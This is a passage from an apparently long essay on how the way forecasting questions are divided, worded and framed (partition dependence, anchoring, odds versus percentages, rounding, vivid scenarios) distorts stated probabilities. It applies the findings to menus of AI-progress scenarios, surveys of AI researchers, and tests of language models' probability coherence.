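| The warmest day is a weekday | 50% or 71% | 57% | 67% | 0.53 |
| K.T. gets a job offer | 50% or 10% | 60% | 48% | 0.69 |

All five differences go in the predicted direction, although the one for IBM is small enough to be chance. The estimates of λ range from about 0.5 to nearly 1, so a single value such as 0.7 doesn't fit every question. They are also calculated as if everyone adopted the division suggested by the wording they saw, but many people didn't. On the Sunday question, 34% of those given the two-way wording still answered within five points of 1/7, presumably because they thought of the seven days anyway. The suggested division therefore probably influenced the people who adopted it more than the table implies.

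Ding and Feldman compared 11 effect sizes with the originals. They classified one as consistent, seven as smaller but in the same direction, and three as absent. One of the seven, for the lacrosse question, has a margin of error that includes zero, so by their own rule it should count as absent. Most of the 11 measure the same answers in two ways, so they are not independent. The bet result did not replicate. With the two-way wording 21% took the bet, and with the other 24% did, though this time nobody received real money for winning.

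Ding and Feldman called the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome for *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* as mixed. The effect on stated probabilities replicated well for the weather and the job offer, although it was generally smaller than in 2003. It was weak for the lacrosse league, and neither stock-market test found an effect.

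The evidence that grouping options changes what people choose is weaker than the evidence that it changes the probabilities they state. A 2005 paper by Fox, Ratner and Lieb reported that people spread their picks of candy across whichever bowls the experimenters had sorted it into. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018), in *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, tested this with 300 children and adults in three experiments. They found no clear evidence of the effect in children and none in adults, even when they matched the original procedure closely. They concluded that the candy task doesn't reliably produce partition dependence, not that the effect doesn't exist. Li and Feldman have replicated other studies from the 2005 paper. A scenario list asks for stated probabilities, so the stronger evidence applies to it, but it would be wrong to assume that everyone who reads a longer list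 will also act differently.

### Knowledge and expertise

Fox and Clemen were mainly concerned with the practice of decision analysts, who help organisations make choices under uncertainty and often ask an expert to divide probability over a prepared list of exclusive and exhaustive events. Scenario menus work the same way. In five studies, Fox and Clemen found the pull towards equal shares both for separate events and for quantities divided into intervals. The pull was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

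An AI specialist therefore has some protection, but how much depends on what she knows. Someone who has seen many summers in Chicago knows roughly how often each temperature occurs there. A specialist can know how today's models work without knowing how often technologies like them speed up or stall, and putting probabilities on a menu requires the second kind of knowledge. Training in probability doesn't seem to make up for lacking it.

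The work on expert lists goes back to fault trees, diagrams of the ways a system can fail, such as the reasons a car won't start. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied what happens when an analyst leaves some causes off such a tree. The probability of the missing causes should move to the branch for all other problems, but people moved too little of it. Researchers had suggested that the listed causes come to mind more easily, that people interpret vague categories differently, or that they treat the list as a hint from the researcher. Fox and Clemen found that these explanations could not fully account for partition dependence.

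The same problem affects the category "anything else" on a scenario menu. If the author of the invented menu thinks the unlisted futures have a 4% chance, she would give them 10% on a list of four with λ = 0.7. If she puts every mixed future in that category and believes they have a 48% chance, as in one example in the previous section, she would give them only 41%. Adding the category makes the list exhaustive, but its percentage is an even poorer guide to her beliefs than the other percentages.

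### Do prediction markets correct the error?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and a contract's price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. If a set of contracts costs too much in total, a trader who notices can profit by selling them, which should push the prices back down. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, tested whether this removes partition dependence and found that it doesn't.

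In their laboratory experiment, 192 people traded on the future values of financial, sports and weather quantities. The researchers divided each range of values into four intervals, then merged the two lowest for one group of traders and the two highest for the other, so that each group saw three items. The Journalist's Resource, in a summary of the same title, gives the example of temperatures in Münster, Germany. Traders who saw separate intervals paid 0.354 for a temperature of 20 to 23.9 °C and 0.496 for anything higher, a total of 0.85. Traders who saw the two intervals merged paid 0.707. On average, splitting an item raised its total price by 0.267 for finance, 0.229 for sports and 0.149 for weather.

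In the formula, a class that goes from one line in three to two lines in three gains (1 − λ)/3. These gaps correspond to a λ of about 0.2 for finance, 0.3 for sports and 0.55 for weather, a much stronger pull than in the invented example. The finance result also conflicts with Ding and Feldman's suggestion, made after they found no effect on their two stock questions, that financial judgments might be less open to it. The difference may come from the method. A person can easily ignore how a question is worded, but a trader can only buy the items on offer, and a scenario menu is more like the trader's list.

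The researchers also ran a game in which 456 players bet on how many games basketball teams would win in the NBA playoffs and how many goals football teams would score in the World Cup. The players' own probabilities for separate intervals added up to more than their probabilities for the merged interval, by a median of 0.20 for basketball and 0.15 for football. The effect remained after several weeks of play and real results.

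Data from existing markets, where nobody varied the list on purpose, show a similar pattern. Prices in 153 markets on economic statistics predicted the figures adequately but leaned towards equal probabilities for all the items listed. According to Caltech's account of the study, the traders in these markets were well-informed professionals at major financial institutions, and in 6.3 million starts in horse races from 1992 to 2001, bettors rated long shots more highly when fewer horses were running. The formula predicts this effect. With λ = 0.7, a horse that bettors believe has a 2% chance would get 6.4% in a field of six and 3.9% in a field of twelve.

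Each of these results has a possible rival explanation. For instance, bettors are known to overrate long shots in general. Sonnemann and colleagues argue that no rival theory can explain all four results. The laboratory and sports experiments are the strongest evidence, because the researchers themselves changed how they cut the list and could compare the prices directly.

### Cancelling the pull

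The simplest remedy is to drop the list and ask a separate yes-or-no question about each class, such as "Will progress be slow?" Each question has two possible answers, so the starting point is always 50%, however many classes there are. The author of the invented menu, with λ = 0.7, would answer 36% for slow, 50% for moderate and 29% for rapid. Those answers stay the same if a colleague later splits "rapid" in three.

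However, they add up to 115%. Dividing each by 1.15 brings the total to 100% but doesn't remove the pull. It gives 31.3%, 43.5% and 25.2%, which are further from her beliefs than her answers on the original list of three.

One more question makes a proper correction possible. Ask for the probability that progress will be "slow or moderate". She believes this has an 80% chance and answers 15% + 0.7 × 80% = 71%. Her separate answers for slow and moderate total 86%, an excess of 15 points. The excess arises because two separate answers include the starting term twice and the combined answer includes it once. That term is (1 − λ)/2, so (1 − λ)/2 = 0.15 and λ = 0.7. To recover her beliefs, subtract 15 points from each answer and divide by 0.7:

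- slow: (36 − 15)/0.7 = 30%
- moderate: (50 − 15)/0.7 = 50%
- slow or moderate: (71 − 15)/0.7 = 80%, which leaves 20% for rapid

Clemen and Ulu based their method on a related property, interior additivity. In the formula, subtracting one yes-or-no answer from another cancels the starting term. "Slow or moderate" minus "slow" leaves 71 − 36 = 35 points for "moderate", and "slow or moderate" minus "moderate" leaves 71 − 50 = 21 points for "slow". These differences are in the ratio of five to three, the same as her beliefs of 50% and 30%, and calculating them doesn't require an estimate of λ. This works only for events that are neither impossible nor certain. Subtracting 71 from 100 gives 29 points for "rapid", when 14 would be in proportion, because people don't pull a certainty of 100% towards 50%. Clemen and Ulu report preliminary evidence that their method reduces partition dependence.

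The correction relies on both the formula and the consistency of a person's answers. It assumes, for example, that her probabilities for an event and its complement add up to 100%. Ding and Feldman tested this by asking people for both, without requiring them to add up. The averages came to about 100% in nine of ten comparisons, all except the stock question with the longer-list wording. Small errors in the answers have a limited effect. If the invented menu's author said 76% for "slow or moderate" where the formula predicts 71%, the estimate of λ would rise to 0.8 and the corrected figure for "rapid" would be 17.5%. If she said 66%, λ would fall to 0.6 and the figure for "rapid" would be 23.3%. Both corrected figures are closer to her belief of 20% than her direct answer of 29% is.

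A more serious difficulty is that people remember their earlier answers. Prava and colleagues found that these influence later ones even in a carefully designed questionnaire, and suggested using a model to correct for that as well. Someone who has just written 36% and 50% may also add them and write 86%, which hides the excess without removing the influence of the earlier answers.

A survey team can avoid the problem by giving different lists to two random halves of its panel. Suppose one half sees three items and puts 24% on "rapid", and the other sees five items, three of them kinds of rapid progress, and puts 32% on those three in total. The gap of eight points equals (1 − λ) × (3/5 − 1/3), which again gives λ = 0.7 and a belief of 20%. A reader who distrusts the formula can still see from the gap how much the figure depends on the cut. A single author can write down her probabilities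 under two or three different cuts, some weeks apart, and check whether any class's total changes.

She could also divide the list into classes she thinks are about equally likely, so that an equal split is already about right. She would then have to give up the familiar headings. In the invented menu, for example, "moderate" would have to be split into more classes than "rapid".

Asking for a range instead of a single number doesn't stop the partition from influencing the answer. In two studies reported in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (Smithson and colleagues, 2009), untrained judges gave lower and upper probabilities, which also shifted with the partition. When the partition suggested by the question clashed with the correct one, some judges widened their ranges to cover both. Smithson and colleagues concluded that ranges may handle conflicting information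 about partitions better than single numbers do. But a range that covers the answers from two partitions can still exclude the judge's belief. For "rapid", a range from 24% to 32% would cover the answers from the three-item list and the list with three rapid items, but not the believed 20%.

Conditional questions may be subject to the effect too. Fox and Levav found in *Partition–Edit–Count* that people typically judge a conditional probability by dividing the possibilities into interchangeable cases, crossing out those that the condition excludes, and counting the rest. Asked how likely rapid progress is if progress isn't slow, someone who counted this way would cross out "slow", see two items left and say 50%. Under the beliefs in the invented menu example, the right answer is 20/70, or 29%.

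### AI scenarios and AI forecasters

The experiments described here concern subjects such as weather, sport, prices and job offers. No published study appears to have given forecasters the same AI futures divided in two different ways, so the case against lists of AI scenarios rests on an analogy. The argument works only if people treat a list of stories much as they treat a list of temperature ranges, and if AI specialists know too little about 2030 to avoid being influenced by how the list is divided.

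There is reason to expect a stronger effect on lists of AI scenarios, because the future of AI has no natural division and respondents have little to go on except the list in front of them. A week has seven days however the question is worded, and many people in Ding and Feldman's study seem to have remembered this unprompted. But some specialists have thought about AI timelines for years, and someone who already firmly believes that transformative AI has a 10% chance by 2030 may choose probabilities that match that forecast. The effect may therefore be weakest among people with settled forecasts and strongest among the economists, officials and members of the public whom survey teams often add to their panels. Any of these teams could test this by sending out a second version of its list.

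The same question applies to language models, which people increasingly use as forecasters. In *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on forecasting agents, the developers instruct a model to let the evidence move its multiple-choice answers away from a "reflexive uniform split". This suggests they considered equal shares a likely fault, but it doesn't measure how often models make that mistake.

The closest measurements are of coherence, or whether a model's answers to related questions fit together. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, studied Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. They gave it 160 items, such as a pair of sentences or a medical research question, each with three exclusive labels, and asked separately whether each label applied. Jev's three probabilities added up to 114% on average, close to the 115% in the invented example.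 The simple formula with a λ of about 0.72 gives this total and also Jev's average of 62% on questions of the form "is it either of the other two?" But it doesn't match Jev's average of 67% on questions of the form "is it not this label?"

The formula fails for Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available language model that Li and colleagues tested on the same questions. When they read its probabilities from the first word of its answer, the three labels totalled 71% on average. Starting from 50% on each question can only push the total above 100%, so something else must be wrong with those answers. Both models were judging a text in front of them, not forecasting.

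Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested forecasts by asking 15 models about a stock's return on the next trading day. They divided the possible returns into four intervals and used a separate session for each interval or combination of intervals. They then calculated the profit that a bettor could guarantee by exploiting contradictions between the answers, known as a Dutch book. The guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The contradictions didn't always match the human pattern of partition dependence, which would make the figure for combined intervals smaller than the sum of their separate figures. One model gave two neighbouring intervals 40% and 38.33%, which add up to 78.33%, but gave the two together 81.67%.

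When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B at once, the contradictions almost disappeared. This doesn't show that a complete list protects a model from partition dependence, because answers can be coherent within each list and still differ between lists. In the invented menu, the probabilities add up to 100% in both the shorter version (31%, 45% and 24%) and the longer one (27%, 41% and 32%), yet the probability of rapid progress differs by eight points. A test for language models would have to present the same future under two different cuts, in separate sessions. It would be easier to run than a test on people, because a model in a new session has no memory of the list it saw before.

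## Do wording, suggested numbers and vivid detail move the probabilities?

An author can keep the same three scenarios and still get different probabilities by asking for odds instead of percentages, renaming an outcome, or expanding a bare heading into a story. A menu can combine all of these, so a reader who doubts a figure, such as the 20% for "rapid" in the invented menu, can't tell from the menu alone which of them affected it. Experiments that vary them one at a time give a better idea, and some effects are much larger than others.

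### Percentages and odds

Anchoring is the pull that a number a person has just seen has on their estimates. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then guessed what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the answer. The effect has held up well since. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated well-known psychology experiments with thousands of people and found anchoring on all four questions it tried.

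Numbers in a forecasting question might influence answers in a similar way, and they may also carry information. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the risks of human extinction and other catastrophes. It also surveyed 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts. For extinction caused by AI, the graduates' median was 2%.

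In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director described surveying the same people again. This time, his team showed them about ten events with their chances, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median was 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The first figure is 750,000 times smaller than 5%.

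The format and the examples changed together, so the survey can't show which mattered. Percentages may push answers up, because people mostly see them between 5% and 95%, and 1% can feel like the bottom of the scale. The examples may push answers down, because a list that runs to 1 in 10 million suggests that tiny probabilities are normal. Respondents were also answering for the second time, which may have changed their answers. Separating the effects of format and examples would take four groups, one for each combination of percentages or odds with examples of rare events or everyday ones, such as dice rolls.

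Karger's team did test part of this with a different list. When it removed the rarest examples, several respondents chose the rarest one that remained. Karger suggested that these people may be bad at judging small probabilities, or that they may only have wanted to say the risk was very low and used whatever number conveyed that.

The same confusion can lead people who are only slightly worried to give a large number. Karger recalled, in paraphrase, that a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist and put it at about 15%.

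Examples can also improve an answer. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States dies of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, and Karger said the true figure was about 1 in 50,000. This was one guess by one person, but a survey team could compare formats in a similar way, by asking about rare events with known rates and seeing which format produces the most accurate answers. In 2024 the institute was running such an experiment, and early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats were more accurate than others.

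The choice matters a lot for remote scenarios. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $10 billion in one unlikely scenario. The expected saving is $500 million if the scenario's probability is 5%, but only about $670 if it is 1 in 15 million.

It is less clear how far this applies to experts. When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not tried giving odds and examples to experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, speaking personally, expected a weaker effect on both groups, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A weaker effect seems likely, but it could still be large. If the second format cut the experts' 6% by a factor of only 1,000, the result would be about 1 in 17,000.

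The tournament results are somewhat reassuring. Experts put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, and superforecasters gave almost the same answer. Both groups answered in percentages, and this format did not stop them from going far below 1% when they had historical data. The groups also did not move far towards each other's numbers on extinction caused by AI. Over the tournament, the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger put little weight on the change, since other news may have caused it and many experts dropped out.

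These results matter mainly for the least likely scenarios on a list. It's hard to imagine that asking for odds would turn 50% for "moderate" into one in a million. An estimate of 4% for a residual category or 5% for a plateau could shift more easily, especially if the survey form accepts only whole percentages, so respondents can't enter 1 in 1,000.

### "All tasks" and "all occupations"

Wording alone may move a forecast by decades. In October 2023 the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers to two questions that sound almost the same. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", while others estimated when machines would be able to do every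 occupation better and more cheaply. The survey team had asked both questions before.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If an occupation is made up of tasks, a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should then be no later than the one for tasks, but in all three surveys it was much later.

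Grace and colleagues do not know why, and the questions differed in more than one word. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well have led them to give later dates. Some people may also see an occupation as more than a bundle of tasks. Connacher Murphy, the lead author of the first LEAP report, commented under Bouchard's post that people could reasonably dispute that the two are equivalent.

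Respondents also reported how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. Extending that pace gives a median of 19 years, which is closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 for all occupations.

The answers also depended on whether the question fixed the dates or the probabilities. Half the respondents saw fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The other half saw probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and gave a date for each. For all tasks, the fixed-date group's answers put a 50% chance at 34 years, and the fixed-probability group's put it at 17. The same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022. Anchoring is a plausible cause, since seeing 50 years on the form makes a long wait look normal, but the survey didn't test that.

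Forecasters given a list of scenarios for the end of 2030 assign probabilities for a fixed date, which is the format that made progress look slower. The Forecasting Research Institute later reversed this by asking its panel when rapid progress would arrive. If the panel's dates turn out earlier than its old percentages would imply, the new format could account for some of the difference.

Other changes of wording moved the answers much less. In the same AI Impacts survey, all respondents divided 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome from machines that can do every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This is a scenario menu in the sense used here, and 38% of respondents put at least 10% on the worst item. In other questions, respondents directly estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Depending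 on the wording, between 41% and 51% of them gave at least 10%, and the medians were 5% or 10%. All these questions used percentages, and the answers stayed within a factor of about two, whereas the graduates' answers to the extinction question differed by a factor of 750,000 when the format and examples changed.

The dates in the table are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel some 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but AI had solved several such problems by the end of 2026. The gap between the two wordings has held up better than the dates, since it appeared in three surveys over seven years. Researchers who have since watched AI take over much of their own programming might show a smaller gap.

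Grace and colleagues treat these differences as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, including the averages. Averaging thousands of answers cancels individual errors in opposite directions, but it can't remove an error that the question causes in everyone's answers. Only asking a second version of the question can reveal that kind of error. Murphy wrote in November 2025 that the LEAP panel included such tests and that the institute would share the results, but it doesn't appear to have published them yet. He also distinguished wording effects from the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities, which he saw as the main problem in the extinction survey. That distinction matters for the complaint that LEAP's ambitious slowest option anchored the answers, because neither the 750,000-fold shift nor the 69-year gap measures how much a set of stories moves probabilities between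 20% and 50%.

### Round numbers

When people give probabilities in surveys, their answers bunch at multiples of 5 and 10 and at 50%. Few people have beliefs about 2030 precise enough to separate 23% from 24%, so they pick a number that comes easily and is about as imprecise as their beliefs. Some people also use 50% to mean "I have no idea". Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin described this habit in 1999, and researchers call the resulting spike at 50% the fifty-fifty blip.

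A round number therefore stands for a range whose width depends on the person. In 2010 the economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari suggested inferring each person's rounding habit from all of their answers. Someone who uses only 0, 50 and 100 throughout a long questionnaire could mean anything from 25% to 75% when they answer 50%. If they have written 32% somewhere, they probably mean something close to 50%.

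The three numbers on a menu tell us less about rounding, but still something. All the figures on the invented menu are multiples of 10, so the 20% for "rapid" could stand for anything between 15% and 25%. At 25%, the $10 million safeguard would just about break even. The appliedAI Institute's menu of 5%, 50% and 45% can't come from rounding everything to the nearest 10. If its staff rounded to the nearest 5, the 45% means 42.5% to 47.5%, a fairly narrow range, but the 5% for a plateau means 2.5% to 7.5%, a threefold range.

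Rounding hardly affects the Brier score, the squared-error measure from the first section. If the author believes 30%, 52.5% and 17.5% but writes 30%, 50% and 20%, her expected score rises by 0.00125, from about 0.604 to 0.605. Rounding matters more when a decision depends on a threshold, or when a scenario is so unlikely that rounding could double its probability or reduce it to zero.

Averaging can hide the answers of people who have no opinion. If 20 of 100 people have no idea how to answer a yes-or-no question about rapid progress and write 50%, while the other 80 have thought about it and average 14%, the overall average is 21.2%. That looks like the group's considered opinion, although nobody may hold it. On a list of three exclusive scenarios, people can't write 50% for each, but those with no opinion may give 50% to the middle one and split the rest. The appliedAI Institute has 50%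 on its middle option, and the LEAP experts averaged 49% on theirs. Either figure may reflect careful judgment, but the published percentages aren't enough to rule out a default answer.

The median of rounded answers can also stay the same while opinions change, because a median at a popular round number doesn't change until enough answers move past that number. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

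### The conjunction fallacy

People often judge a story to be more probable than the class of events it belongs to, but it can't be. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman told 142 students about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy.

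At a 1982 congress on forecasting, one group of professional analysts estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension and made it easier to believe, even though adding the invasion could only make the whole forecast less likely.

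Critics have argued that people in these studies misread the question. "Probable" can mean "plausible", and next to a feminist bank teller, a plain "bank teller" may sound like one who isn't a feminist. Sides, Osherson and colleagues tested this in 2002 by letting people bet on statements with unambiguous wording. People made the error as often when betting as when stating probabilities. But when Charness, Karni and Levin repeated the Linda experiment in 2010, people made the error much less often if they were paid a small amount for the right answer. The error rate fell further when people could discuss the question in pairs, and further still in groups of three. Asking for counts also reduced the error in one of the 1983 experiments, from 65% of people when they estimated percentages to 25% when they estimated how many out of 100 men fitted each description.

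The error is real, but people can often avoid it if they see both statements and have a reason to think carefully. An author who puts a probability on a story usually has no plain statement to compare it with. Neither did the analysts in 1982, because each group saw only one of the forecasts. An author can avoid the error by writing down the plain version first and treating its probability as a ceiling for the story.

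In the AI Impacts survey, adding a specific cause to a question may have raised the probabilities people gave. In one group of 1,321 researchers, 47% gave at least a 10% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similar. In another group of 661, 51% gave at least a 10% chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The second figure should be lower, since loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. This is weak evidence, because chance alone could produce a four-point gap between groups of this size.

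### When experts imagine many futures

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested detailed scenarios on experts in political and economic forecasting for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins describes the exercise in a review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, one question was whether Canada would break up. The experts' probabilities for the plain outcomes added up to 1. Tetlock then divided these outcomes into many detailed futures, which combined the separatist party's election results, the referendum result, the state of the economy and the level of acrimony. The experts' probabilities for these futures added up to 1.58 on average.

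Each story seems possible on its own, and 20% sounds modest for something that seems possible, but eight such stories add up to 160%. Partition dependence also raises the total for an outcome that takes up more lines, but when the whole list must add up to 100%, that increase has to come from the other outcomes. Tetlock's experts judged the futures without that limit, so their probabilities added up to more than 100%.

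The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who combine many small ideas and can more readily see the case for opposing outcomes than hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but their probabilities for the detailed futures added up to 2.09. Someone who is good at seeing how each future could come about will find all of them plausible.

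The usual remedy is to scale the probabilities so that they add up to 100%, but this doesn't restore the original numbers. Suppose the person who wrote the invented menu leaves "slow" at 30% and "moderate" at 50%, but writes three vivid stories about rapid progress and gives each of them 15%. Her total is 125%. After scaling, "slow" has 24%, "moderate" 40% and "rapid" 36%, up from 20%, because she wrote stories only about rapid progress. In Tetlock's exercise, the experts adjusted their numbers to add up to 100% at the end, and the foxes' accuracy still fell to the level of the hedgehogs'. Collins concluded that the exercise confused the foxes without opening the hedgehogs' minds.

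Defenders of scenarios can reasonably reply that a story may remind people of a real possibility they had overlooked, so the detail corrects an estimate that was too low. An experiment that Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 shows that detail can make estimates better or worse. They asked students for either the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause, or the separate chances of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes. The single answer averaged 58% and the separate answers added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of 92%. For accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes, the single answer was 32% and the separate answers added up to 53%, which was further from the true figure of 8%.

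In both cases, listing the parts raised the total, whether or not it was already too high. Scaling the answers to sum to 100% doesn't correct this. The single answers, 58% and 32%, scale to 64% and 36%, while the totals of the listed parts, 73% and 53%, scale to 58% and 42%, which is further from the truth. Adding detail helps only when an author has underestimated the thing she is describing, and she seldom knows that in advance.

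The effect of vivid detail on accuracy therefore depends on the subject. In Tetlock's study, simple rules that extended the recent past did better than the experts, and in such a field a vivid account of every possible upheaval is likely to mislead. AI may be different. Todd's review found that forecasters have mostly underestimated its recent progress, so a few detailed stories about rapid progress might have improved many forecasts made in 2023. But that judgment relies on hindsight, which a forecaster in 2026 doesn't have when deciding whether current forecasts of AI progress are still too low.

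An author can get much of the benefit at less risk by writing the stories first and the percentages later. She should then change an earlier estimate only if a story includes something concrete that the estimate left out. If her 20% for "rapid" already allowed for automated AI research, a gripping story about it should not change the number. If she had never thought of it, she can revise the probability of "rapid" directly instead of adding up the probabilities of the stories within it.

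### What readers take from a menu

Most people only read menus and never fill one in. Research on weather forecasts suggests that they can use the percentages. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) reviews experiments in which well-calibrated probabilities led people to make better weather-related decisions and to trust the forecast more. In one set of experiments, it made little difference whether the forecast used percentages or frequencies, or positive or negative wording. Matching the forecast to the decision mattered much more. People made few errors when they saw the probability that the wind would exceed 20 knots. A menu seldom matches a decision so closely, and its readers can't build up trust by checking forecasts against the weather every day.

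Numbers communicate probabilities more reliably than words. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) ran an experiment with 1,202 people on official scales that give terms such as "likely" a numerical range. People who saw numbers, with or without the words, agreed with the scale more closely than people who saw only the words, and better distinguished low probabilities from high ones. The numbers also reduced the fifty-fifty blip, an excess of answers at 50%. This evidence suggests that readers are more likely to misunderstand a menu that calls rapid progress "unlikely" than one that gives it a 20% probability.

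But a reader can understand a number and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes found in 2020 that people who saw a candidate's probability of winning an election were more certain of the result than people who saw the candidate's expected share of the vote. Many confused the two, and seeing the probabilities made people less inclined to vote. Likewise, someone who sees a "moderate" scenario at 50% and two others at 30% and 20% may remember only that experts expect moderate progress, even though the other two scenarios have a combined probability of 50%.

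Stories can also change what readers believe. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning, and they then thought the result they had imagined was more likely. In 1985, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students who read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it than students who imagined nothing, while those who read about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely. These were small, old studies on other subjects. If the pattern carries over to AI, a story about a household robot that loads the dishwasher could raise a reader's estimate, while one about thousands of automated researchers working at superhuman speed could lower it, whatever the true chances.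 Publishers could check this cheaply by asking some readers for the probability of the plain class before they read the story and others afterwards.

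## Do forecasting tournaments support giving single-number probabilities?

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that a force of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean that the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the story to argue for numbers. A stated probability of 30% is hard to mistake for good odds, though the way a list is divided or a question is worded can still distort a single-number probability.

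Numbers also let outsiders check a forecaster's calibration, which nobody can do with a phrase like "a fair chance". Forecasting tournaments have done this on a large scale since 2011, and they provide the best evidence that people can give useful probabilities for single events.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started a competition in which five university teams forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock at the University of Pennsylvania, produced the best forecasts two years in a row. Its volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office in Italy before 1 January 2012, and could change them as often as they liked until the question closed.

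The project used the Brier score on its original scale, from 0 (perfect) to 2. A volunteer who gave an event 90% scored 0.02 if it happened and 1.62 if it didn't. The project averaged the scores over all the days a question was open, so forecasters gained by being right early. Pay didn't depend on accuracy, but the best forecasters appeared on a leaderboard.

In the first year, the project also ran an experiment that randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each training module took about 45 minutes. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiment. The scores in the table come from a later analysis, *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016).

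| Training | What it taught | Average Brier score, year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.42 |
| Scenario | Imagine more futures, including the best and worst cases; question assumptions; use decision trees; don't overpredict change; keep the probabilities of exclusive outcomes to a total of 100% | 0.38 |
| Probability | Look up how often similar events have happened; average several estimates; extend trends; watch for overconfidence | 0.38 |

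Probability training and scenario training each improved accuracy by about a tenth. Mellers and colleagues compared more than a thousand forecasters and found that probability training helped more, by a margin that chance would produce about one time in forty. Chang and colleagues, who included only the 384 forecasters who had attempted more than 30 questions, found no difference. The evidence that one module beat the other is therefore weak, and the experiment could not settle the question later because the project merged the modules in the second year. The merged training, which the team revised each year, improved scores by 12%, 6% and 7% in the next three years.

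In scenario training, trainees imagined futures to reach a probability for one plain question, such as whether Berlusconi would leave office. They didn't give each story a probability, so the training's success doesn't support scenario menus. In Tetlock's earlier exercise on Canada, experts did give each story a probability, and the total came to far more than 100%. Someone writing a menu can more safely use stories to test a probability, such as 20% for "rapid", without giving each story its own entry.

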